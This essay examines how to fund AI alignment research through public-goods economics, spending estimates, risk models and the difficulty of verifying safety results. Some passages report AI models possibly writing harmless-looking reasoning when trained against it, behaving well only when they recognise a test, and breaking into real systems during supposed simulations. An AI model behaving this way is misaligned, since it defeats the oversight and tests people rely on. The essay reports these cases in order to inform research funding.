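# How to Pay for AI Alignment Research: Levies, Spending Mandates, Grants, Institutes, Prizes and Purchase Commitments

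## Why too little alignment research gets paid for

Alignment research is research on making AI systems reliably act as people intend, and on checking that they do. It is needed because developers train a large language model on huge amounts of text and then adjust it with further examples and feedback, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. A model that behaves well in the cases they looked at can still behave badly elsewhere. Companies can sell the results of capability research, which makes AI systems more able whether or not it makes them safer, because people pay for more able systems. Alignment research often has no such customer, and economists have a standard reason to expect too little of it.

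Money for alignment research buys tools such as Petri, a free set of alignment tests that anyone can run on any large language model. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released it in October 2025. One AI model simulates a range of situations for the model under test, and another scores the transcripts for deception, flattery or cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK government's AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. The nonprofit Meridian Labs now develops it.

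Other projects produce a method. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had an AI read a training dataset and estimate the likelihood of several kinds of misbehaviour before anyone trained a model on the data. The researchers wrote more than 5,000 questions, covering 17 models and 32 datasets, to test such forecasts. Frontier models did poorly when simply asked for a forecast. The researchers' own approach flagged harmful training examples that a frontier model had missed. Removing those examples from real training data usually improved models' alignment on a multiple-choice test, but it was unclear whether it helped in open conversation.

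### Public goods and Samuelson's condition

Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others, and excludable if its owner can shut out people who do not pay. An AI chip is both, and the market for chips works well. A satellite network is excludable but not rival, because a new subscriber takes nothing from existing ones. Ocean fish are rival, but it is hard to stop people from catching them. A public good is neither rival nor excludable. A stable climate is the usual example. Petri comes close, because new users take nothing from existing ones, and Anthropic cannot stop a competitor from running code that is already public.

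The inputs to alignment research, which include computing power, funding and specialised people, are rival and excludable, as Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, but the knowledge it produces is often a public good. Whoever pays for the research therefore bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. A spillover is the part that goes to people or companies who did not pay. Free riding means leaving others to pay for something one will benefit from anyway.

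How much research would be the right amount? With bread, each buyer keeps buying until another loaf is worth no more to them than its price. A unit of a public good serves everybody at once, so one has to add up what it is worth to all of them. Paul Samuelson put this into mathematics in a 1954 paper, "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure", building on Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the preceding 75 years. In its simplest form the condition is

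b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ = c

where each b is the marginal benefit to one beneficiary, meaning what one more unit is worth to them, and c is the marginal cost, what that unit costs to produce. Fund the good until the two sides meet. If the left side is still larger, a charge on each beneficiary of slightly less than the unit is worth to them would cover its cost, and everyone would come out ahead. If the left side is smaller, no set of charges that people would willingly accept could pay for the unit, and they should keep their money. A company acting alone looks only at its own b, so it stops much earlier.

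### Five companies and one project

If a project costs 100 and is worth 30 to each of five companies, it is worth 150 to them together, so it is worth doing. But any company that paid for it alone would lose 70, so none will do so.

The companies could split the cost. If all five pay 20, each gains 10. But if one stays out and the other four pay 25 each, it gains the full 30 and they still gain 5 each. If two stay out, the remaining three would each have to pay about 33 for something worth 30 to them, so the deal collapses. Four committed companies could therefore still fund the project, because none of them could leave without ending it. But we should expect the five to quarrel over which one gets to benefit without paying.

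In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett analyzes the general problem using countries rather than companies. He thinks countries that coordinate will probably supply an all-or-nothing good when their combined benefits exceed its cost, even if no single country's benefit does. Coordination is easier in small groups, and there are few frontier companies (those that develop the most capable models). The Information reports in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the three companies are already planning a joint safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027.

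There are two reasons to be less hopeful than Barrett about research. First, everyone in the example knows that the project is worth 30 to each company, but nobody knows the value of real research beforehand, and each company has a motive to understate how much it values the work. Second, Barrett's own chapter describes how smallpox eradication struggled for funding. It took about $98 million in one-time international assistance and saved the United States alone an estimated $150 million every year, so the United States could have paid for all of that assistance and made its money back within a year. Yet voluntary contributions were, in Barrett's word, "miserly", and the programme nearly failed. We should worry more about a speculative project whose benefits would only slightly exceed its cost.

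The theory supports more funding only for some kinds of research, and only up to a point. Suppose a way to stop chatbots from making up facts also costs 100 but is worth 120 to each company. One company will pay for it alone, and the others will copy what they can. Now suppose a study of a remote kind of failure costs 100 and is worth 15 to each company. The companies' benefits add up to 75, so if nobody else gains, the study fails Samuelson's condition and should not be funded.

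Somebody else usually does gain, though. If the same study is worth 40 to the general public, its total value is 115 and it should go ahead, yet the five companies would be right by their own accounts to turn it down, even if they cooperated perfectly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a market failure: many harms from AI fall on third parties, and harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace give companies little reason to spend on preventing them. Agreement within the industry solves the free riding among companies and leaves this gap untouched. (Racing between companies pushes spending down further.)

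### What makes the good global

Within a country, taxation is a well-tested way to fund public goods. States pay for national defence, for example, by taxing people whether or not they want to contribute. Barrett even says that the state is best understood as an institution for solving problems of this sort. Nothing similar exists between countries, because the United Nations cannot tax and countries choose whether to join treaties.

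National governments, like companies, have too little reason to pay for alignment research, because both its benefits and the harms it might prevent cross borders. A test published in London works just as well in Beijing, and a model that misbehaves can do damage far from the company that trained it. A government can tax its citizens and fund research up to the point where the benefit to them equals the cost, but it has no particular reason to count the benefit to everyone else.

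A state with enough at stake may still pay for a global public good whatever other states do. Economists call such actors a "privileged group". Blomquist and colleagues think the great powers might act this way on AI safety, for instance by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests. They add that acting without coordination could also fuel a race between these powers, which would undo some of the benefit.

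### Three ways for contributions to combine

So far the example has assumed that research contributions add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions to a public good can combine in other ways. Suppose five contributors put in efforts of 2, 3, 5, 5 and 9. Under the summation rule, everyone gets the total of 24. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions work this way, since it does not matter who makes them. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest effort counts, so everyone gets 9. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest effort counts, so everyone gets 2. Disease eradication works this way, since it fails if the disease survives in even one country.

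A published alignment method resembles a best-shot good, because once one team has worked out how to forecast misbehaviour from training data, a second team that discovers the same thing adds little. Best-shot goods are supplied when one party wants them badly enough to pay the full price, and otherwise they tend to be delayed. The March of Dimes, an American charity, paid for research on both polio vaccines because Americans feared polio, and the whole world has used them since. No rich country had the same motive to pay for research on tropical diseases. Barrett cites an estimate that in 2000 only 10% of global research funds went to the 90% of the disease burden that falls on the world's poorest people.

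The resemblance is looser before anyone knows which approach will work. At that stage, several teams trying different things raise the odds that one succeeds, and a lot of knowledge builds up in small steps, so research looks more like a sum of everyone's efforts.

The weakest link matters in adoption, because a method for preventing dangerous behaviour protects people only from models whose developers apply it properly. One rule is that developers should not train a model on signals about its "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before answering, because a model penalised for what it writes there might learn to write harmless-looking reasoning and carry on as before. Anthropic knew this, but Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the company accidentally broke the rule in around 8% of training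 episodes for its Claude Mythos Preview model, in at least the second independent incident of the kind. Safety does not depend strictly on the worst developer, since a careless developer with a weak model and few users does less harm than a careless leader. But publishing more research would not have prevented an accident like this one, because the company had already read the research.

The temptation to free ride also differs between the rules. Under the weakest-link rule, if my effort is the smallest, cutting it lowers what everyone gets, including me. My effort is wasted under the best-shot rule if somebody else is going to make the best effort anyway. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* reports experiments in which players moved one after another, and free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under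 the best-shot rule. The players were not AI companies, but the result suggests that free riding threatens the invention of methods more than their adoption, where carelessness, cost and haste may matter as much as free riding.

### The part that companies do pay for

A good part of alignment research makes products better, so the claim that markets neglect alignment research is too broad. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025), a legal and economic study of frontier AI, gives the example of models inventing facts. Unreliable answers slow the adoption of AI in fields like finance, so a company that solved the problem would gain a large advantage over its rivals, and companies surely spend heavily on it. Another example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This training technique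 began as alignment research, and companies have refined it extensively because it is central to products people want to use.

The incentive weakens as failures become rarer. Work on an unlikely catastrophe attracts few customers in the short term, and a young company quickly spending its investors' money worries more about falling behind than about a remote liability. The study predicts that exploratory research will suffer most, because its costs come up front and its results spill over to everyone. It cites reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research prioritized more. When the question's examples also included everyday problems such as biased decisions, about the same share wanted higher priority, but fewer answered "much more". This is consistent with catastrophic risks being the neglected part, though a survey of opinions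 cannot establish how much research those risks would justify.

A company's incentive to invest in safety also depends on its place in the supply chain. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses game theory to study one provider that trains a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally leads the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because it is not fully compensated for the surplus its safety work creates. These results are theoretical, and the analysis covers problems like toxic output and misinformation as well as deliberate misuse.

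Companies can also keep results secret. A test suite kept inside a company is non-rival but excludable, which makes it a club good like the satellite network. Secrecy strengthens the motive to invest because competitors cannot copy the result, but it also wastes much of the result's value because they cannot use it. Companies will willingly share some results. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference of AI scientists from several regions, identifies areas of "mutual interest" where developers would gain by sharing research widely. They have a shared interest in safety because a disaster at one company could turn customers and regulators against all of them, much as happened to the American nuclear industry after the Three Mile Island accident.

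However, a company that shares a finished result might not have paid for the work just to share it, since sharing costs little once the work exists. Anthropic needed Petri for its own models, which was reason enough to build it, and gave it away afterwards. Research that no single company needs that much is most at risk of going unfunded.

### Tensions in the public-goods view

Blomquist and colleagues have made the fullest attempt to apply this theory to AI safety. They match the three rules to different tasks. Shared standards for safety assessment depend on the sum of many contributions. Basic monitoring has to exist wherever anyone develops or deploys AI, so the weakest country matters most. Breakthroughs such as better formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a specification) call for concentrating resources on a best shot. They recommend no particular policy,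 and much of the paper is about what could go wrong with the idea.

Their main political worry is that calling safety everyone's responsibility may let the few companies and states that build the most capable systems, and could do the most to make them safe, escape blame. This is a fair warning, but it concerns who should pay and doesn't change the economics. Even if alignment research benefits everybody, the frontier companies could still be made to pay for it.

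Poorer countries may see safety requirements as an unfair limit on their development, imposed by the countries that created the problem. Many raised a similar objection in the climate negotiations. Blomquist and colleagues do not think a promise of later abundance will satisfy these countries if they have no say now.

A harder problem is that safety and capability research overlap. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, can improve oversight but also help someone build a more powerful system. Governments may then refuse to share it with rivals, in which case it is no longer a public good in practice. The overlap also makes room for "safety-washing", where developers describe capability advances as safety work. Some work does seem to separate cleanly from capabilities, such as testing protocols, incident response and shutdown mechanisms. Technical alignment research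 itself does not seem to, which makes it harder to fund as a pure public good.

They also fear that the label could discourage private spending if companies expect to have to share research they paid for. The label alone seems unlikely to do this, but a duty to publish might, unless it came with some payment.

### Raising the money and deciding what it buys

Any scheme for closing the gap has to raise money, from taxpayers, companies, donors or foreign governments, and decide which research to fund. It can do one well and the other badly. The Alignment Project, a grant programme of the UK's AI Security Institute, had to do both. Several partners brought the fund to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. To choose projects, the programme shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications, had expert reviewers and a moderation board assess the full proposals, and funded 60 projects.

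In practice, funders want a say in how their money is spent. The permanent members of the UN Security Council help decide which peacekeeping missions to support and also pay most of the cost. Barrett observes that this helps get the missions funded, but that the more widely the costs are shared, the stronger the pressure to change who decides. With alignment research, part of the danger is instead that funders will have too much say. If companies both pay for the research and choose it, they will probably choose work that improves their products, which they had reason to fund anyway.

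A funder must also decide when to pay. Push funding, such as a grant or a salary, pays for work before anyone knows its result. With pull funding, such as a prize, the funder promises money in advance and pays only for a result. A push funder has to pick the right people and loses the money if they fail. Pull funding moves that risk to the researchers, but the funder has to describe what counts as success before anyone has achieved it.

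## How much is spent and how much would be justified

Any plan to raise money for alignment research has to start from how much the world already spends on it and how much would be worth spending. Donors publish a lot about their spending, governments less, and companies almost nothing. Economists' estimates of the right amount range from zero to most of what people consume.

### What donors, governments and companies spend

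Manifund, a platform where donors fund proposed projects, keeps a running list of funders called the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Its figures add up to about $566 million given in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving, the American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of each total.

The $1.85 billion figure is probably too high, because it counts some money twice, where one funder on the list gives to another, and includes some money that will go to other causes. For example, the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's guess for a programme that also covers biological and cyber defence, and by 1 November the foundation had not published a list of its grants.

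Grants committed in one year also often pay for several years of work. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The new grants include $68 million for one research group over three years and more than $70 million for another over two, so researchers' spending will rise more slowly than donors' commitments.

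Figures for government spending are patchier, and they conflict. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as half a dozen national and European bodies began paying for the work. *Safety Research & Resources* puts government programmes at about $160 million for 2024–2025, slightly less than Coefficient alone committed in 2024. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they count different things. The second source's figure for Open Philanthropy, only about $10 million a year, is also doubtful, so its total of $250–400 million for the whole field is probably too low. Even if governments spent more than donors in 2023, donors will be well ahead in 2026 unless public budgets have also grown several-fold.

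Frontier companies do not publish how much money they spend on alignment research. The closest figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute, covered in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers only Anthropic in the week of 13 to 20 July and leaves out salaries. Anthropic also decided what to count as safety work.

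That 6% could still be a lot of money. If a company spent $10 billion a year on research compute, 6% would be $600 million, more than all the donors on Manifund's list gave in 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, although much of that compute will presumably serve customers. Companies may well be the largest funders of safety research, but outsiders cannot tell. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, which gets about 37 times as much scientific attention as that sum would predict. A likely reason is that companies pay for much of the work themselves.

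Excluding the companies' own spending, the world spent about $700 million on AI safety in 2025 and may spend $2 billion in 2026. Goldman Sachs expects $1 trillion of AI-related investment worldwide in 2026, including $581 billion in the United States. The worldwide total is about 500 times the $2 billion for safety. The comparison is rough, since much of the trillion pays for data centres that run existing products, and the $2 billion also covers policy work, security and training. Nobody has published a total for alignment research alone, but it must be smaller.

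### Jones's formula

A small share might still be the right share. The economist Charles Jones tried to work out the right amount, using the methods governments use to decide what a safer road is worth. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines a typical person with income y who spends x on reducing the risk that AI kills everyone and consumes the rest, c = y − x. At the end of a period of perhaps ten years, the catastrophe happens with probability δ(x), which falls as spending rises. If it does not happen, the person goes on to enjoy the rest of their life, which is worth V. They choose x to make this as large as possible:

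u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming c, and β shrinks future benefits a little because people prefer benefits sooner. At the best choice, a dollar moved from consumption to safety gains exactly as much as it loses:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in risk from one more dollar of safety spending, times the value of the life it protects. Multiply both sides by x, divide both by u′(c) × c, and write s for the share of income that goes to safety. The result is

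s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

The first factor, η, is the elasticity of risk to spending, which is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second, δ, is the risk itself. The third, v, is the value of the person's remaining life divided by what they consume in a year.

Jones picks deliberately low numbers for a first estimate. If 1% more spending reduces the risk by 0.01% of itself, η is 0.01. The risk is 1% over two decades. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, and the average American consumed about $56,000 in 2023, so v is about 180. Then

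0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

This puts safety spending at 1.8% of consumption, or slightly less as a share of income. The estimate is rough because η and δ change with the amount spent.

### What the full model recommends

Jones splits the risk into a part that no amount of money can remove and a part that shrinks as spending grows, with each extra dollar reducing it by less than the one before. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% over ten years and half of it is removable. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

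Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

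Spending is lower when money works very well (12.5%) than at baseline, because the job takes less of it.

Jones then ran the model ten million times with randomly drawn assumptions, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. Justified spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and exactly zero in 33.1%. Only 1.8% fell in between, because the first dollar does the most good in this model. No spending is justified unless that dollar is worth spending, and when it clearly is, a great many more are too.

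The best spending is zero when

ξ × T × WTP < 1

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years, and WTP is what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. At baseline this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. Make the money five times less effective, or the removable part five times smaller, and the product falls to 0.6. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, it falls to 0.3. The zeros therefore come from runs in which the risk is small, hard to reduce, or both.

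There is a problem with the baseline, though. By assumption, spending a year's GDP removes half of half of a 1% risk, which is a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that is worth $25,000 to each person. But a year's GDP in the model is the same as a year's consumption, or $56,000 each. The spending costs more than twice what it buys. (The first dollars do better than the average, but they still buy only about 62 cents of safety each.)

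The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft. The model measures income over a ten-year period but values a life at 180 single years of consumption. If both are in years, v is ten times smaller, the product in the zero condition is 0.3 rather than 3, and the best spending at baseline is zero. The quick estimate of 1.8% becomes 0.18% a year over a decade. In the draft's introduction, Jones does spread the cost over the years, turning a willingness to pay more than a year's income into 5–10% of income annually. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones repeats that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is usually justified, but the draft's calculations do not seem to support this.

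The justified amount depends heavily on ξ, the effectiveness of spending, which Jones had to guess, so this doesn't show that the world should spend nothing. If spending 1% of a year's GDP, about $850 per American, could remove as much risk as the baseline assumes a whole year's GDP would, the benefit would be almost 30 times the cost. Counting future generations would also strengthen the case for spending.

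### The most that people should be willing to pay

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get much larger numbers by asking how much eliminating the risk would be worth. They imagine a planner who cares about everyone's welfare and expects AI to take over economic decisions. The economy grows at, say, 30% a year if the AI shares human goals, but everyone may die if it doesn't. They calculate the largest share of consumption people could give up every year, forever, in exchange for eliminating the risk, without lowering the planner's expected welfare.

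The planner would give up 87.5% of consumption each year to eliminate a 10% risk of immediate extinction, assuming growth of 30% and that people discount the future at 3% a year. With growth of 5%, the figure is still about 71%, because most of what people would lose is being alive. The planner would give up at least 10% even if the risk were a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction 50 years later.

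Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in safety and alignment research is "colossal". However, they calculated the most that would be worth paying for complete safety, which no one can currently buy. A person might pay almost everything they own for a cure for a fatal disease and still be right to refuse an expensive treatment that probably does nothing. Their model has no counterpart to Jones's η, so we can't use it to work out how much to spend on research that might reduce the risk a little. They also cite an old estimate of current spending, $50 million for 2020, and donors alone now expect to give more than 30 times as much.

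### What a dollar of research buys

Nobody has measured how much spending on alignment research lowers the risk of catastrophe. Human extinction happens at most once, so researchers can't compare counts before and after the spending, as a road engineer can compare deaths before and after installing a barrier. They have to look at things that might be related to the risk. In *Alignment Forecasting*, screening training data raised test scores without clearly improving open conversation. Estimating the effect on the probability of human extinction from such results would take several more steps, all of them guesses.

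Newer models have the same gap. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) studies how an AI company should divide its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in a dangerous world and from 25% to 14% in a safer one. Gan's model fits the question better than Jones's because the resources go specifically to safety research. But Gan assumed how effective that research is, so the results show what would happen if it worked that well.

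The size of the risk is also uncertain. Growiec and Prettner list published guesses from below 0.01% to above 95%. In Jones's formula, that range alone changes the product by a factor of almost 10,000.

These totals also cover every way of reducing the risk, of which alignment research is only one. Jones starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Most of that loss came from people staying at home and businesses closing, and very little of it was research. The equivalent for AI might include delaying a powerful model, securing data centres or preparing for engineered pandemics. Delay alone could easily cost more than all the alignment research anyone has proposed. If 1% of GDP were justified for everything, the right amount for research might be a tenth of that or a thousandth, and neither economic model provides a way to tell.

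Even a correct estimate of the total value of research would not settle whether to fund the next project, which has to meet Samuelson's condition on its own. Suppose the first billion dollars of research were worth $50 billion and the second were worth half a billion. The $2 billion would buy research worth $50.5 billion, but the second billion would still lose $500 million. Some extra money could even do harm, if it paid for work that mainly made AI systems more capable. Research that saves lives for less than $10 million each, the value placed on a life, may also be a poor use of money if something else saves them for much less.

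Spillovers are still a good reason to think current spending on alignment research is too low, whatever the ideal total is. The models are also evidence that the stakes are high enough to justify spending far more than $2 billion if the spending works, but they are much weaker evidence for any particular figure.

### How much money the field can absorb

Spending also has a practical limit, called absorptive capacity, which is the amount of money a field can spend well in a given period with the people, managers and equipment it has. Beyond that limit, funders pay more for the same work or support weaker projects.

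The best available headcount is rough. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that technical AI safety had the equivalent of 600 full-time workers in 2025, up from 300 in 2022, and that policy, advocacy and other non-technical work had 500, up from 100. The author found organisations with an AI tool and estimated their safety staff from their websites. The technical list includes 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. It also includes one organisation twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

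The real number is probably higher because, as a commenter pointed out, the method mainly finds people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and misses university researchers who do similar work under another name. The list also doesn't show how many other scientists could switch fields, which a funder with a lot of new money would most like to know.

The technical workforce grew by about 21% a year, while the donations on Manifund's list should more than triple between 2025 and 2026. If the whole field kept growing at 21%, donations per person would rise from about $500,000 to about $1.4 million. Companies and governments employ some of these people, so the money per person in the rest of the field is higher still. Some of the increase can go to compute, since experiments on large models need a lot of it, and some will go to salaries. Coefficient encourages the groups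 it funds to budget for both, partly so that they can compete for the best people. Higher pay may draw in researchers who would otherwise work on capabilities, but it can also mean paying the same people more for the same work.

Coefficient reports "more promising projects than there are people to work on them", and its own staff time is the main limit on its grantmaking. It has responded by making larger grants with fewer approvals. It approved one $10 million grant, to set up an institute where leading mathematicians would work on AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation. This approach saves staff time but leaves less time to assess whether a plan is good.

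Two small-grant programmes, by contrast, turned down most of their applicants. The first round of grantmaking.ai, a new programme housed at Manifund, drew 581 applications for $1 million. Reviewers endorsed 91 and the programme funded 33, at about $30,000 each. Another fund, for research on keeping AI systems open to correction, supported eight of more than 100 applicants. So some people can't get modest sums even as the largest funder looks for people to fund. Both can be true if the shortage is mainly of experienced people who can lead a research group or judge other people's work, since a newcomer with a three-month project can't use $20 million.

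Capacity also grows with funding, though slowly. Groups need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient considers money today worth more to them than the same money in two years. A funder who waited until the field could spend a billion dollars well might wait a long time, because the field could not build that capacity without funding.

The economic models leave all this out. One percent of US GDP, about $300 billion a year, would pay for 300,000 researchers at a generous $1 million each, 500 times the number of technical staff in the 2025 count. AI could ease the shortage of researchers, since a funder can buy compute for AI agents faster than it can train scientists. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research already took about 12% of its research compute in that July week. But someone still has to decide what the agents work on and check their results, and the people who can do that are the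 scarcest.

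## What makes alignment research hard to buy

A funder of alignment research often cannot tell whether the work succeeded. By comparison, a government that pays for a bridge can send an engineer to inspect it, and one that pays for a vaccine can count infections in a trial. Successful alignment work may also help someone build a more capable model. Much of the research needs models and compute that only a few companies have. The work may be useful only until some date that nobody knows, and AI is changing what a research budget pays for.

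### Checking whether the work succeeded

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. One of the argument's eight main claims is that the models probably lack strong abilities they could hide. The report also lists weaknesses in the argument. For example, models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and a model that recognizes a test might behave well only during it. Anthropic rated the risk as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

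METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. But they thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because alignment training or safeguards had worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

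If a government had promised to pay Anthropic for getting this risk down to "low", then on METR's best guess it would have had to pay, and it would mostly have been rewarding the models' limited abilities. The alignment research might have contributed very little.

The October review was "relatively lightweight", since METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. More access helps, but it doesn't settle everything. METR had much more access when it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also did not think Anthropic's previous report had adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was "very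 low". If a contract had tied payment to the threshold, the two sides could have argued for years about whether the models had crossed it.

Checking is also expensive, and it misses things. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious. An outside funder could not have run this search, because Anthropic holds the transcripts.

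### Results that also advance capability

Even evidence about safety can help a competitor. When METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it contained confidential details that could speed up its competitors. That may well be a good reason, but the redactions leave the public unable to check METR's conclusions.

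The same problem affects some of the research that experts most want. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, had 53 experts rate areas of AI reliability and security research. The top-ranked area was the study of how abilities emerge as models grow. This could warn people about a dangerous ability before it appears, but a company planning its next model would also love to know which abilities it will get for its money. (The ranking is only a rough guide, because the top area's scores came from three or four people.)

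A funder therefore has to subtract any harm a result brings forward by making models more capable from the value of that result. If a finding prevents $50 million of expected harm but brings forward $60 million of harm from more capable models, buying it makes the world worse off. Keeping the finding secret might avoid the $60 million of harm, but it would also stop other developers from benefiting.

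The funder also has to decide which projects count as safety research, and the people who know each project best usually want the money. Some proposals would avoid that decision by having companies disclose their research rather than having officials classify it.

### Models and compute that only companies have

In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI explains why it supports the Alignment Project, the British grant programme. It says independent researchers often struggle to do work that depends on frontier models and a lot of compute. The programme typically gives a project between £50,000 and £1 million, with optional access to compute. That is plenty for a mathematician but would not pay for repeated training runs on a frontier model, even if a company allowed them.

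O'Brien and colleagues asked their experts whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress in each area. The experts rated eight areas as highly important but out of reach on that budget. Some involve understanding a model in depth, such as by working out its internal mechanisms or getting it to reveal what it knows. The others involve security engineering, such as protecting the computers and keys that guard a model. The survey's recommendations include subsidised access to frontier models, which companies would have to agree to sell.

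METR (2026) needed access to the best internal models at four companies for its work on frontier risks. On 15 October, Anthropic went further and began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, as Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese outlet *Nihon Jiji Shimbun*. Anthropic did this voluntarily, but even a foundation with a billion dollars could not have bought the same access from a company that refused. A company has some reason to refuse when the research might embarrass it.

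Plenty of alignment research needs none of this. OpenAI points out that companies have no particular advantage in many kinds of useful research, including theoretical and exploratory work. Outsiders can also run some experiments on smaller public models, though they then have to find out whether the results hold for larger ones.

### An unknown deadline

A company that hands most of its AI research to its own models puts them in charge of building their successors. If the models tend to take harmful actions, this could make things worse, the American think tank IFP warns in a report on automated AI research. A method for detecting that tendency is worth much more before the handover than after it.

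Nobody knows when AI research will be fully automated. IFP cites statements by leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that put this at 2028, and a simple forecast by METR in which AI can do over 99% of the tasks by 2032. It is also unclear how much automation would speed up progress. Anthropic's tests show a faster trend since its Mythos models, but independent tests by the research organisation Epoch AI showed no speedup as of August 2026.

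Because the date of the handover is uncertain, delays in funding lower the chance that research will be finished in time. Suppose the handover is equally likely to come in the middle of each year from 2028 to 2032, and a result is useful only if it arrives before the handover. A project that finishes at the end of 2028 has an 80% chance of being in time. If it has to wait two years for a legislature to pass a levy, the chance falls to 40%, which halves the project's expected value. These dates are made up, but the same reasoning applies to any plausible ones.

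Results can also go out of date, because a method that works on this year's models may fail on next year's. For this reason, OpenAI wants some funding to go to research that would still matter if today's main methods stop working. Some research should probably wait, though. If AI will soon be able to do a study for a tenth of the price, and nobody needs the answer before then, a funder should save its money for something more urgent.

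### From salaries to compute

O'Brien and colleagues list a shortage of skilled researchers among the field's main bottlenecks. AI can now do some of their work. IFP describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time (five to seven days). According to a critic's list in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that this was ordinary business.

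The safety problem had a score, though, so the models could check whether an idea had worked. Research without a score is harder for them. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task. METR thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

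A foundation with $1 million might once have paid two researchers for a year. It can now pay one and spend the other half-million on AI agents and experiments. This makes its budget more flexible, since it can start or stop using agents at short notice. A grant paid in equal instalments over three years works well for salaries but is a poor fit for compute.

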